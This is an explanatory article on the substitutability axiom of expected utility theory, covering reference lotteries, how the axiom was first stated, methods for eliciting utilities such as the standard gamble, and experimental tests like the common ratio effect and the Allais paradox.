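# The Substitutability Axiom and Reference Lotteries in Expected Utility Theory

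## What the axiom says and how a lottery can stand in for an outcome

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a consistent person ranks options whose results depend on chance. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, and the value of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944. They derived the averaging rule from a short list of assumptions about preferences, called axioms.

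The substitutability axiom is one of these assumptions. It says that if a person values two things equally, swapping one for the other inside a gamble doesn't change the gamble's value. Together with the continuity assumption, it lets an analyst turn any gamble into a single chance of the best outcome, and then rank two gambles by comparing two probabilities. Decision analysis, which breaks hard choices into probabilities and values, depends on that step. In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), Fishburn and Wakker name Robert Clemen's 1991 textbook among the works that rest on independence, the family of conditions to which substitutability belongs. They write that such methods "can be justified only if independence can be justified".

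### Lotteries, indifference and a measuring scale

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Exactly one of the outcomes will occur, so the probabilities add up to one. *The Axioms of Rational Behavior*, a lecture for MIT engineering students (Apostolakis, 2007; MIT OpenCourseWare, 2007), gives the example of a 60% chance of $5 and a 40% chance of nothing. A surgical operation and a bid for a contract are also lotteries in this sense. A sure outcome is a lottery with one outcome at probability one, and the prize in a lottery can be another lottery.

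Someone who is indifferent between two options has compared them and found them equally good, which is different from being unable to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry questions, for instance, whether a person should be able to rank two more people becoming literate against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Adding a small bonus to one option usually shows whether someone is indifferent or unable to compare. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever comes with an extra $100. Someone who cannot compare a career in law with a career in music will probably still be unable to rank them after $100 is added to one. The difference matters because the axiom permits swaps only between things of equal value. It is easy to miss in the formal literature. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, defines indifference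 as the absence of a strict preference either way and relies on his ordering axiom to rule out incomparability.

A reference lottery is a lottery between only the best and the worst outcome under consideration, and it is used to measure how much someone values the outcomes in between. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An analyst offers her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and looks for the chance of Cardiff at which she values the lottery the same as Bangkok. This chance is Bangkok's indifference probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example it is 3/4, which puts Bangkok three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers at the ends of the scale can be chosen for convenience. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, and if Amsterdam is 1 and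 Cardiff is 5, it has a utility of 4. Apostolakis points out that the outcomes at the two ends need not be possible results of the gamble being evaluated. One must be at least as good as every result of the gamble and the other at least as bad, so the same scale can be used for several gambles.

### The axioms

[p, A; 1−p, B] denotes a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A ≻ B means that the person strictly prefers A to B, A ~ B that she is indifferent between them, and A ⪰ B that she finds A at least as good as B. The list is close to the one in Drużdżel's *Risk Attitudes and Utility Functions*, a university course on decision analysis.

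- Ordering: for any two lotteries, A ≻ B or B ≻ A or A ~ B, and the comparisons are transitive. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, and the same goes for indifference.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some p for which B ~ [p, A; 1−p, C].
- Substitutability: if A ~ B, then [p, A; 1−p, C] ~ [p, B; 1−p, C], for every C and every p.
- Reduction of compound lotteries: a lottery played in stages is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. If the prize with probability p is itself a lottery between A and B, for instance, then [p, [q, A; 1−q, B]; 1−p, C] ~ [pq, A; p(1−q), B; 1−p, C].
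- Monotonicity: if A ≻ B, then [p, A; 1−p, B] ≻ [q, A; 1−q, B] exactly when p > q.

Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a reference lottery exactly as good as it. It fails for a person who would refuse any risk of death for any sum of money. No lottery between a good prize and death is exactly as good to her as staying alive with nothing, because she takes the prize if it is certain and refuses the lottery at any lower probability. Fishburn grants that continuity has some common sense but regards it mainly as a requirement for using real numbers as utilities. Drużdżel adds a separate assumption that no outcome is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

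Under reduction, only the final probabilities matter. Drużdżel describes it as "no fun in gambling", since it rules out a taste for suspense or for playing in stages. Many mathematical treatments do not list reduction as an axiom but build it into their definition of a lottery. Fishburn, for example, defines lotteries as probability distributions, so a two-stage lottery and its one-stage counterpart are the same object.

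Apostolakis states substitutability for whole decision problems, saying that replacing one consequence with another of equal value cannot affect the decision maker's solution. He also lists an assumption that most texts leave out. If two consequences are possible only when some event happens, the decision maker should rank them the same way before and after learning that it has happened.

The names of the axioms vary from text to text, and "substitutability" can be misleading. Ozbek's *Expected Utility* (2024) uses it for the assumption that every outcome has a reference lottery of equal value, which is a form of continuity. For anyone checking a proof or a software manual, the formula is a more reliable guide than the label.

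| Axiom | Drużdżel | Apostolakis | Ozbek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | orderability, transitivity | preferences exist, transitivity | preference order |
| Continuity | continuity | quantification of preferences | substitutability (for outcomes), solvability (for lotteries) |
| Substitutability | substitutability | substitution of consequences | Herstein–Milnor independence (50–50 mixtures only) |
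| Reduction | decomposability | no separate axiom | part of the definition of a mixture |
| Monotonicity | monotonicity | comparison of lotteries | monotonicity |

### From the axioms to expected utility

Let L be any lottery that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The reference lottery R(u) gives the best outcome with probability u and the worst with probability 1−u.

By continuity, each outcome xᵢ has an indifference probability uᵢ, so that xᵢ ~ R(uᵢ). By monotonicity, this number is unique, since a reference lottery with a higher chance of the best outcome is strictly better. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

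Substitutability now allows the analyst to replace x₁ in L with R(u₁). The axiom covers lotteries with two branches, so she first bundles all the other outcomes into a single prize C, which reduction permits. She then does the same for each outcome from x₂ to xₙ. The person is indifferent between the lotteries before and after each swap, so by transitivity the person is indifferent between L and the final lottery. That final lottery has two stages, and every first-stage prize is a reference lottery.

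Reduction collapses the two stages. The best outcome arrives with probability p₁u₁ by way of the first branch, p₂u₂ by way of the second, and so on, which gives

L ~ R(U), where U = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ.

This U is the expected utility of L, which is the average of the indifference probabilities weighted by the chances of the outcomes. Every other lottery has an expected utility calculated the same way, and by monotonicity the person prefers the lottery with the higher one. The averaging follows from the laws of probability once every outcome has been replaced by a chance of the same prize, so the argument doesn't have to assume that she values lotteries by averages.

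In an example with money, the best outcome is $1,000 and the worst is $0. A man values $400 the same as a 60% chance of $1,000, and $700 the same as an 85% chance. He holds a gamble with a 50% chance of $400, a 30% chance of $700 and a 20% chance of $0.

| | $1,000 | $700 | $400 | $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gamble | – | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| After replacing $400 | 30% | 30% | – | 40% |
| After replacing $700 | 55.5% | – | – | 44.5% |

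In the second row, the 50% chance of $400 is replaced by a 50% chance of a ticket that has a 60% chance of winning $1,000. This adds 30 percentage points to the chance of $1,000 and 20 to the chance of nothing. Replacing $700 adds another 25.5 points to the chance of $1,000. The man should therefore value his gamble the same as a 55.5% chance of $1,000 and refuse to trade it for a 55% chance.

The gamble ranks higher even though it pays $410 on average and a 0.55 chance of $1,000 pays $550. This fits his earlier answers, which showed that he gives up average payout for safety, since he values $400 in hand the same as a lottery that pays $600 on average. The calculation applies that attitude to the more complicated comparison. If his indifference probability for $700 were 0.83, the gamble would be worth a 0.549 chance of $1,000 and the ranking would flip, so a small error in the answers an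 analyst gets from him could reverse the advice.

The figure of 0.60 is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so it does not mean that $400 gives the man 60% of the satisfaction of $1,000. Fishburn distinguishes this kind of utility from an older one, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and measures how strongly a person wants something, with no gambling involved. In the older sense, the sum halfway in utility between $0 and $100 is the x for which the step from $0 to x matters as much as the step from x to $100. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, it is the sum that a person values the same as a coin toss between $0 and $100. The two sums can differ, and the two kinds of utility can then rank the same gambles differently. The derivation above concerns only the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind.

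### The indifference, weak and strict versions

The substitutability axiom is the indifference version of independence. The weak preference version says that if A ⪰ B, then [p, A; 1−p, C] ⪰ [p, B; 1−p, C], and the strict preference version replaces ⪰ with ≻ throughout, for p above zero. Fishburn and Wakker note that all three versions are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. Without such conditions, one version can hold while another fails.

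The weak version implies the indifference version, since indifference is weak preference in both directions. The indifference version does not by itself imply the strict version. For example, a person might like a sure $1,000 best and a sure $0 least, and value every chance in between equally, so that a 1% chance of $1,000 is as good to her as a 99% chance. She never violates substitutability when the only outcomes are $1,000 and $0. Yet she prefers a sure $1,000 to a 50% chance of it, and is indifferent once both options carry an extra 50% risk of getting nothing, which violates the strict version. She also satisfies the continuity axiom as stated above and the monotonicity axiom in the University of Toronto's *Utility Theory* lecture, which uses only "at least as good as". The strict form of monotonicity excludes her. A list of axioms that contains only the weak form of monotonicity needs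 a stronger continuity axiom to exclude her.

A person can also violate substitutability even though mixing never changes his strict preferences. Suppose a man values tea and coffee equally when either is certain. If there is any chance of getting no drink, he first makes that chance as small as possible, then breaks ties in favour of tea. If he strictly prefers one lottery to another, he still does after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. But he violates substitutability, because he is willing to swap tea for coffee when both are certain and objects to the same swap inside a lottery with "no drink".

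Fishburn derives the indifference version as a lemma from ordering, the strict version and a continuity axiom. Roughly, let A ~ B, with both better than C, and suppose that mixing B with C gave something strictly better than mixing A with C in the same proportion. By continuity, adding a little more C to the B mixture would make it exactly as good as the A mixture. This diluted mixture is the same as mixing C, in the original proportion, with B′, a lottery that gives B with a small chance of C instead. B′ is worse than B and hence worse than A, so by the strict version its mixture must be worse than A's, which contradicts their being equally good. So a text that states only the strict version still allows B to replace A in a mixture, provided that it also assumes ordering and a continuity axiom like Fishburn's.

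The mathematicians I. N. Herstein and John Milnor showed in 1953 that the independence axiom can be weakened even further if the continuity axiom is strengthened. They required the indifference version only for 50–50 mixtures. Ozbek works out how much continuity is needed when monotonicity is also assumed. If only single outcomes are guaranteed to have a matching reference lottery, a higher expected utility still implies a strict preference, but two lotteries with the same expected utility may not be of equal value. To guarantee that they are, every lottery must have a matching reference lottery. The textbook axioms avoid this problem because their substitutability holds at every probability, so the chain of swaps produces a matching reference lottery for any lottery.

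### How the condition came to be stated, 1944–1952

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down the substitutability axiom. According to Fishburn and Wakker, its absence "caused great confusion" because economists could see that expected utility implied independence but could not find where the theory assumed it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed it implicitly by combining indifference classes with probabilities as if each class were a single lottery. An indifference class is the set of all lotteries that a person values equally, and it is in effect what they called a utility. Combining classes this way makes sense only if it does not matter which lottery from a class goes into the mixture, which is the substitutability axiom.

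They defended the step by analogy with physical measurement. The combined mass of two objects stays the same if an object of equal mass replaces one of them. Fishburn and Wakker reply that experiments have established this for masses, but the corresponding claim about lotteries has no such support.

In a little-noticed 1949 paper, Norman Dalkey identified the hidden assumption. The first published statements of the condition, by the economist Jacob Marschak and by John Nash, appeared in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Both used the indifference version. Marschak's paper grew out of discussions at the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) use letters and personal communications to argue that Nash probably reached the condition on his own. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud explained in print why the 1944 theory had seemed not to need it.

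Later writers often credited the axiom to the MIT economist Paul Samuelson, although Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, describes him as at first a severe critic of the theory. In 1950 he exchanged letters with the statistician Leonard Savage. Samuelson convinced Savage that the theory needs independence in full strength, and Savage persuaded him that independence is a reasonable demand, at first with an argument about bets that guarantee a loss. That summer Samuelson found a defence he liked better, after what he called "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

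The defence starts from ordinary goods, which often affect each other's value. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, so she cannot value the two separately. The outcomes of a lottery are different, because only one of them will happen. A person with a 50% chance of a left shoe and a 50% chance of a right shoe will never own a pair. What she would get in one branch therefore gives her no reason to value the other more or less. If A and B are equally good to her, they should remain so whatever outcome C is in the other branch. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made the same point in passing, and both Dalkey and Marschak used it before Samuelson's version appeared in 1952.

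The argument is strong against objections about interactions between things a person receives, but weaker against concerns about the lottery as a whole. Someone may value certainty for its own sake, or may feel worse about winning nothing if a sure million was on offer. The University of Toronto lecture mentions this kind of regret as a possible reason why people violate the axiom. A defender of the axiom can answer that "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is a different outcome from plain "nothing" and should have its own utility. That answer saves the axiom but makes it harder to use. The analyst measures the utility of $400 on its own and then uses that number to evaluate a gamble, which is legitimate only if $400 is the same outcome in both places. The axiom allows fewer swaps when an outcome's description has to include more of the surrounding lottery.

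## How to measure utilities with reference lotteries

The derivation of expected utility starts from indifference probabilities, which an analyst has to get by asking someone questions. If people obeyed the axioms exactly, every way of asking would give the same utilities, apart from random error. In experiments, the utilities differ systematically depending on how the questions are asked, sometimes by enough to reverse a recommendation.

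### The probability equivalence method

The probability equivalence method asks directly for the indifference probability of a sure outcome. It has five steps.

1. Fix the best and worst outcomes. Every outcome that matters to the decision must lie between them. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, give the example of 80 years in perfect health and immediate death.
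2. Offer easy choices at extreme probabilities. Most people prefer a 99% chance of $1,000 to a sure $400, and a sure $400 to a 1% chance of $1,000. An unexpected answer here often means that the person has misunderstood the question.
3. Narrow the range from both ends until the person finds the two options equally good, and ask for confirmation of the final figure.
4. Repeat for the other outcomes, keeping the same best and worst. Better outcomes should get higher probabilities.
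5. Cross-check the results with a question of a different form, preferably on another day.

In the third step, asking respondents to make a series of choices works better than asking them for a number. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) cites evidence that choices lead to fewer inconsistencies. Some interviewers start with a high chance of the best outcome and lower it in steps, which is simple but approaches the answer from only one side. Others hide the pattern of the search so that respondents can't finish early by always picking the same option.

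The substitutability axiom provides a cross-check for the fifth step. The man in the earlier example values $400 the same as a 60% chance of $1,000, so he should value a 50% chance of $400 the same as a 30% chance of $1,000. If he answers 24% instead, the implied utility of $400 is 0.24/0.50 = 0.48. This lowers the value of his gamble from a 55.5% chance of $1,000 to a 49.5% chance, so he should now swap it for a 55% chance.

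A small gap is not a concern, because dividing by 0.50 doubles any imprecision in the answer. When the gap is large, Wakker and Deneffe would have the client resolve the inconsistency. He may decide that the certainty of $400 swayed him, or that he answered 24% carelessly. If he stands by both answers, no single utility for $400 fits them. The analyst can then analyze the decision with 0.48 and with 0.60 and report whether the advice changes.

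### The standard gamble

In medicine, the probability equivalence method is called the standard gamble. The respondent chooses between living in a state of ill health for a given time and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise causes immediate death. If death has utility 0 and full health has utility 1, the utility of the state is the value of p at which the respondent is indifferent between the two options. Health economists multiply these utilities by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years, which they use to compare treatments. For example, ten years in a state with a utility of 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years.

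The main alternative in health economics is the time trade-off, which involves no risk and asks how many years in full health are as good as a longer period in the impaired state. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (2025), a UK study, used the standard gamble instead for patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Seizures are short and intermittent, and the researchers thought people would find it easier to consider a risk than to trade away days of life. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* (2026) describes a variant of the standard gamble that asks for the highest risk of fatal treatment failure a person would accept in return for a complete cure. That risk is 1 − p, so the variant also gives p.

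Questions about illness and death are nearly always hypothetical. In *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026) tested whether this distorts the answers. They added a payment scheme designed to reward truthful answers, and ran one experiment with 498 Dutch students and another with 1,298 members of the US public. The payments made no difference to standard gamble or time trade-off answers. They concede that it is hard to explain to respondents why telling the truth pays under the scheme, which may have weakened the incentive.

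### Three other ways of asking

The certainty equivalence method keeps the lottery fixed and varies the sure outcome. If a woman values a 50% chance of $1,000 the same as a sure $350, then $350 has a utility of 0.5. The analyst can then ask about a coin toss between $350 and nothing to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and so on. This method needs outcomes that come in fine gradations, such as money or years of life. Probability equivalence needs only finely graded probabilities, so it is better suited to comparing outcomes such as blindness and deafness.

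*Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) introduced the lottery equivalence method, which compares two lotteries, neither of which offers a certain outcome. The substitution check above is an example. Suppose one lottery gives outcome x with probability q, the other gives the best outcome with probability r, and both otherwise give the worst outcome. If the two lotteries are equally good, the utility of x is r/q.

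Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method also compares two lotteries, but it varies an outcome instead of a probability. In their experiment on length of life, subjects imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose an operation.

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | Y years |

Each subject named the Y that made the operations equally good. The average was 11.3 years. The subject's answer then replaced the 6 years in the table, and the question was repeated. The next averages were 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Each increase under disease 2 makes up for the same loss of three years under disease 1. If p is the probability of disease 2 and x₀, x₁, x₂ are the successive durations, then

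p[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1−p)[u(5) − u(2)] = p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The steps from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are therefore equal in utility whatever p is, so neither the analyst nor the subject needs to know p. The result also holds if the subject misjudges p, as long as the misjudgement stays the same throughout.

| Method | What it asks | What it assumes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence | What chance of the best outcome is as good as x for sure? | The person treats probabilities at face value and has no special liking for certainty | Outcomes have no fine gradations and the respondent can handle probabilities |
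| Certainty equivalence | What sure outcome is as good as this lottery? | The same | Outcomes are money or time, and the respondent finds it hard to state probabilities |
| Lottery equivalence | What chance of the best outcome is as good as a chance q of x? | The person treats probabilities at face value | Sure outcomes seem to distort the answers |
| Tradeoff | How much more in one event makes up for a loss in the other? | The event carries the same weight in every question | Probabilities are unknown or distorted, and there is time for more questions |

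The tradeoff method has drawbacks of its own. Each question uses the previous answer, so errors build up. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the error in the ninth value is about three times the error in the first if the errors are independent. The analyst also can't choose where the scale ends, and four subjects were left out of the analysis because no length of life was long enough to balance their last question.

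### How the methods disagree

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) compared the two most common methods by using each subject's answer under one to set the question for the other. Suppose someone says a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $350. If later asked what chance of $1,000 is worth $350, they should answer 50%. Subjects' answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments.

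A distorted view of probabilities can't explain this. If a 50% chance feels like 42%, it feels that way in both questions, so the answers should still match. Hershey and Schoemaker propose that the sure amount in a probability equivalence question becomes a reference point. People who feel they already have the $350 see the gamble as a chance to win $650 or lose $350. Because they dislike losses, they demand a higher chance of winning. Hershey and Schoemaker also examined random error, anchoring, regret and several other explanations, but none could account for the pattern by itself.

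McCord and de Neufville criticised the standard methods because the measured utilities depend on the probability used in the questions. An analyst who measures a client's utility for money with 50% chances can get a different curve from one who uses 75% chances, even though the client's preferences have not changed. They linked this to the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to sure outcomes over risky ones.

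Wakker and Deneffe found that the tradeoff and probability equivalence methods can disagree widely. The tradeoff method assigned utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 to durations that averaged 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years. The 20 subjects who also answered probability equivalence questions about their own durations gave average utilities of 0.535, 0.698 and 0.875. For money, the averages were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, which are closer to the tradeoff values but still significantly higher.

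### One group of students, five methods

The 2007 experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five methods on the same 65 economics students at the University of Murcia. The researchers paid each student €36 for five sessions of about an hour, at least a week apart, and used a different method in each session. Students took home a practice question beforehand and had to explain their answer before the session began.

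The questions concerned two health states, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. A person in state A has some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression, but can still do usual activities such as work, study and leisure. State B is the same except that the person cannot do these activities. The researchers excluded two students from the analysis of state A and 19 from that of state B because their choices implied that they did not always want to live longer.

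The table gives the median answers for 24 years in state A. The utilities in the last column follow from these medians if every year of life counts equally. Each lottery results in either the outcome shown or death.

| Method | Question | Median answer | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence | What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as 24 years in A? | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Certainty equivalence | How many years in A are as good as that chance of 24 healthy years? | 27 years | 0.60 |
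| Value equivalence | That chance of how many healthy years is as good as 24 years in A? | 28 years | 0.79 |
| Lottery equivalence, varying the probability | What chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in A? | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Lottery equivalence, varying the duration | A 35% chance of how many healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in A? | 11 years | 0.46 |

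"That chance" is each student's own answer to the probability equivalence question, so the second and third answers should both have been 24 years. Substitution also implies that if 24 years in A are worth a 0.68 chance of 24 healthy years, a 0.35 chance of 24 years in A should be worth a 0.238 chance (0.35 × 0.68) of 24 healthy years. The median lottery equivalence answer was 0.17, which implies a utility of about 0.49 instead of 0.68. The median was below the predicted value for both health states and all three durations. This comparison doesn't depend on how the students valued extra years of life, because both questions use the same 24 years. It does assume reduction as well as substitutability, because 0.238 comes from multiplying the probabilities of two stages.

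The two lottery equivalence methods gave similar results, with no significant differences, when every year was counted equally. This agreement would suggest that expected utility can still be used if sure outcomes are avoided, but Bleichrodt and colleagues say there is little empirical support for counting years equally. When they gave later years less weight, the two methods disagreed significantly in every comparison. The experiment also used a fixed order, with probability equivalence always first, although the researchers found no sign that answers moved closer to expected utility in later sessions.

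### Correcting the answers

One remedy is to keep the familiar questions and correct the answers using prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. According to the theory, people typically overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones, which is called probability weighting. They also give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count about 2.25 times as much.

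Both push standard gamble utilities up. Someone who underweights a 68% chance of full health needs a higher chance to accept the gamble. And if the sure health state is the reference point, full health is a gain and death is a loss. Let H be the true utility of the state, w⁺ and w⁻ the weights for gains and losses, and λ the degree of loss aversion. At the indifference probability p, the possible gain and the possible loss balance:

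w⁺(p)(1 − H) = λw⁻(1 − p)H, so H = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a 68% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.52 and a 32% chance of a loss about 0.34. The students' median answer of 0.68 then becomes a utility of about 0.40, while their lottery equivalence answer of 0.17 becomes about 0.70. The correction reverses the gap between the two methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that their students distorted probabilities between 10% and 20% less than the standard estimates imply. When they fitted the parameters to their own sample, the number of pairs of methods that differed significantly for 24 years in state A fell from seven to four out of ten. Some improvement was to be expected, since the fitted model has more parameters to adjust.

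An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) used corrections of this kind to remove the gap between probability equivalence and certainty equivalence. They recommend corrected utilities only when an analyst can't go back to the client and resolve the inconsistencies in person.

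The correction also depends on a guess about the reference point. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, tried three versions on 45 people's valuations of arthritis. The version that treats every outcome as a gain agreed best with the time trade-off. The version with both gains and losses gave much lower utilities, but they considered it more psychologically plausible. They argue that time trade-off utilities are too high, so two methods can agree because they share a bias.

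Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured weighting and loss aversion separately for each of 97 students. Correcting for both lowered the average standard gamble utility of a mild health state from 0.75 to 0.506 and the time trade-off utility from 0.665 to 0.492, leaving no significant difference between the two. However, the official Dutch value for the same state is 0.876, and it is hard to believe that slight problems with walking and daily activities halve the value of life. Lipman and colleagues call for more research because the corrected values are so low.

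These biases also occur outside student samples. Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2026), in *Making Everyone’s Preferences Count*, found both probability weighting and loss aversion over health in a nationally representative US sample. The consequences for health budgets can be large. Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *A Feasible Estimation of a “Corrected” EQ-5D Social Tariff*, cite a health state whose standard gamble utility drops from 0.59 to 0.46 after correction, which raises the benefit of a full cure by almost a third, from 0.41 to 0.54. Their own survey of 1,676 people in Spain shows that individual corrections are feasible on a national scale. They corrected answers to time trade-off questions, and to a risky variant of those questions, for probability weighting and the declining value of later years, but not for loss aversion.

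### Changing the questions

The other remedy is to ask questions that people answer with less distortion. Lottery equivalence removes the sure outcome, but it asks people to compare two gambles and still assumes that they don't distort the stated probabilities. It also magnifies mistakes. When the question uses a 35% chance, an error of one percentage point in the answer changes the utility by almost three points.

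Baucells and Villasís (2015), in *Equal Tails*, propose giving all the options in a comparison the same range of outcomes. For example, the $400 question could replace the sure $400 with an 80% chance of $400, a 10% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of nothing. Both options now range from $0 to $1,000, so neither has the special appeal of a guaranteed result. If the man values this lottery the same as a 58% chance of $1,000, then 0.8u + 0.1 = 0.58, where u is the utility of $400, so u = 0.60. In their experiments, the modified certainty and lottery equivalence methods gave results consistent with the tradeoff method. The modified lottery equivalence method is particularly useful for outcomes without a numerical scale, where the tradeoff method is hard to apply. However, the modified questions are more complicated, often with three possible outcomes instead of one.

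When a single client has time to spare, the best approach is to use two methods and discuss any disagreement between the results with the client. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest probability equivalence and lottery equivalence for medical decisions, since neither requires an assumption about the value of extra years. In a large survey, the analyst can't go back to each respondent and should therefore report both corrected and uncorrected utilities.

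### When someone accepts no risk of the worst outcome

If a respondent turns down the standard gamble at every probability offered, the interviewer should first find out why. One respondent in a study by van Osch and colleagues objected to gambles over years of life because "God decides what will happen, not I". This respondent was rejecting the exercise, so no utility can be inferred from the refusal. Others may refuse a 1% risk of death because they think of it as much larger than it is, but accept a risk of one in 10,000.

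Even when a person refuses a lottery, the analyst learns a lower bound on her utility. A woman who turns down a 99.9% chance of full health because of the 0.1% risk of death has shown that her current state has a utility above 0.999. If the operation she is considering has a 2% death rate, the analyst can advise against it without knowing her exact utility. Recording her utility as 1 would be a mistake, because it would mean she sees no benefit in being cured.

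If the decision requires a number, the interviewer can use a chained gamble, which starts with a milder worst outcome and links it to death in a second step. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place on Tissue- and Implant-based Breast Reconstruction?* (2025) added this method because its participants were facing a potentially terminal diagnosis. Suppose a woman values living with chronic pain the same as a treatment with a 99% chance of full health and a 1% chance of paralysis. She also values paralysis the same as a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of death. Substituting the second lottery for paralysis gives a 99.6% chance of full health and a 0.4% chance of death, which, according to her answers, is as good as living with the pain.

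Some people regard certain health states as worse than death. For such a state, the interviewer offers a choice between certain death and a gamble that yields either full health or the bad state. With death at 0 and full health at 1, the utility of the state is −p/(1−p), where p is the probability of full health at which the person is indifferent. The utility is −1 when p is 50% and −99 when p is 99%. It has no lower limit, so a few extreme answers can dominate an average. *Assessing a dire fate* (2025) describes an experiment in which 198 participants tried different procedures. The procedures that used the same question format for states better and worse than death were better at assigning lower utilities to more severe states.

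Refusing every risk of death, however small, violates the continuity axiom. Critics of the axiom think such a refusal can be reasonable, because death may be so much worse than pain that no chance of curing the pain justifies any risk of death. Defenders reply that people routinely accept tiny risks of death for small benefits, for example by driving across town to a better restaurant. A critic can say that drivers ignore the risk rather than accept it. But someone who consistently refused such risks would always have to choose the option with the lowest risk of death, however small the difference and whatever else was at stake.

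Another reply uses the chained gamble. A person who trades pain against a risk of paralysis, and paralysis against a risk of death, can't refuse to trade pain against a risk of death without giving up substitutability, transitivity or reduction. To keep those axioms, she has to refuse one of the first two trades as well. That is a serious drawback, but it doesn't prove her irrational, since she can consistently refuse to risk death to escape paralysis, however high the chance of recovery. An analyst should then leave death off the utility scale and show her the risk of death for each option separately.

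## How to test whether people obey the axiom

The students in Murcia valued a 35% chance of a health state less than substitution implies. Most tests of the axiom are simpler, using a pair of choices and no measured utilities.

### The common ratio test

Kahneman and Tversky published the best-known version in 1979. It has two questions:

- Sure-thing question: $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000?
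- Scaled-down question: a 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000?

The scaled-down chances are a quarter of the original ones, and the test is named after this common ratio. In the sure-thing question, 80% of respondents took the $3,000. In the scaled-down question, 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000. The original questions were hypothetical and used Israeli pounds, though later papers usually quote the sums in dollars.

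Suppose a woman prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. By continuity, she values $3,000 the same as some chance q of $4,000, and q must be above 0.8. In the scaled-down question, she chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Substitutability lets the analyst replace the $3,000 with a ticket that has a chance q of winning $4,000. By reduction, a 25% chance of that ticket is equivalent to a 0.25q chance of $4,000, which is more than 20%. If q is 0.85, for example, it is equivalent to a 21.25% chance. She should therefore take the 25% chance of $3,000.

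By the same reasoning, someone who prefers the 80% chance of $4,000 should also prefer the 20% chance. Two of the four possible pairs of answers therefore violate expected utility theory. The common ratio pattern is to take the sure $3,000 and then the 20% chance of $4,000, and the reverse pattern is to take the 80% chance of $4,000 and then the 25% chance of $3,000. If the same people answered both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, at least 45% of them showed the common ratio pattern. Nobody can now work out the exact share, because the raw data are lost, according to Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*

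The French economist Maurice Allais proposed a test of this kind in 1953. In his example, a person prefers 100 million francs for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, but prefers a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. His other problem, the Allais paradox, is more famous. People first choose between a sure $1 million and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many choose the sure million in the first problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The two problems differ only in what both options share, which is an 89% chance of $1 million in the first and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, a part that both options share should not affect the choice.

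### Substitution or reduction?

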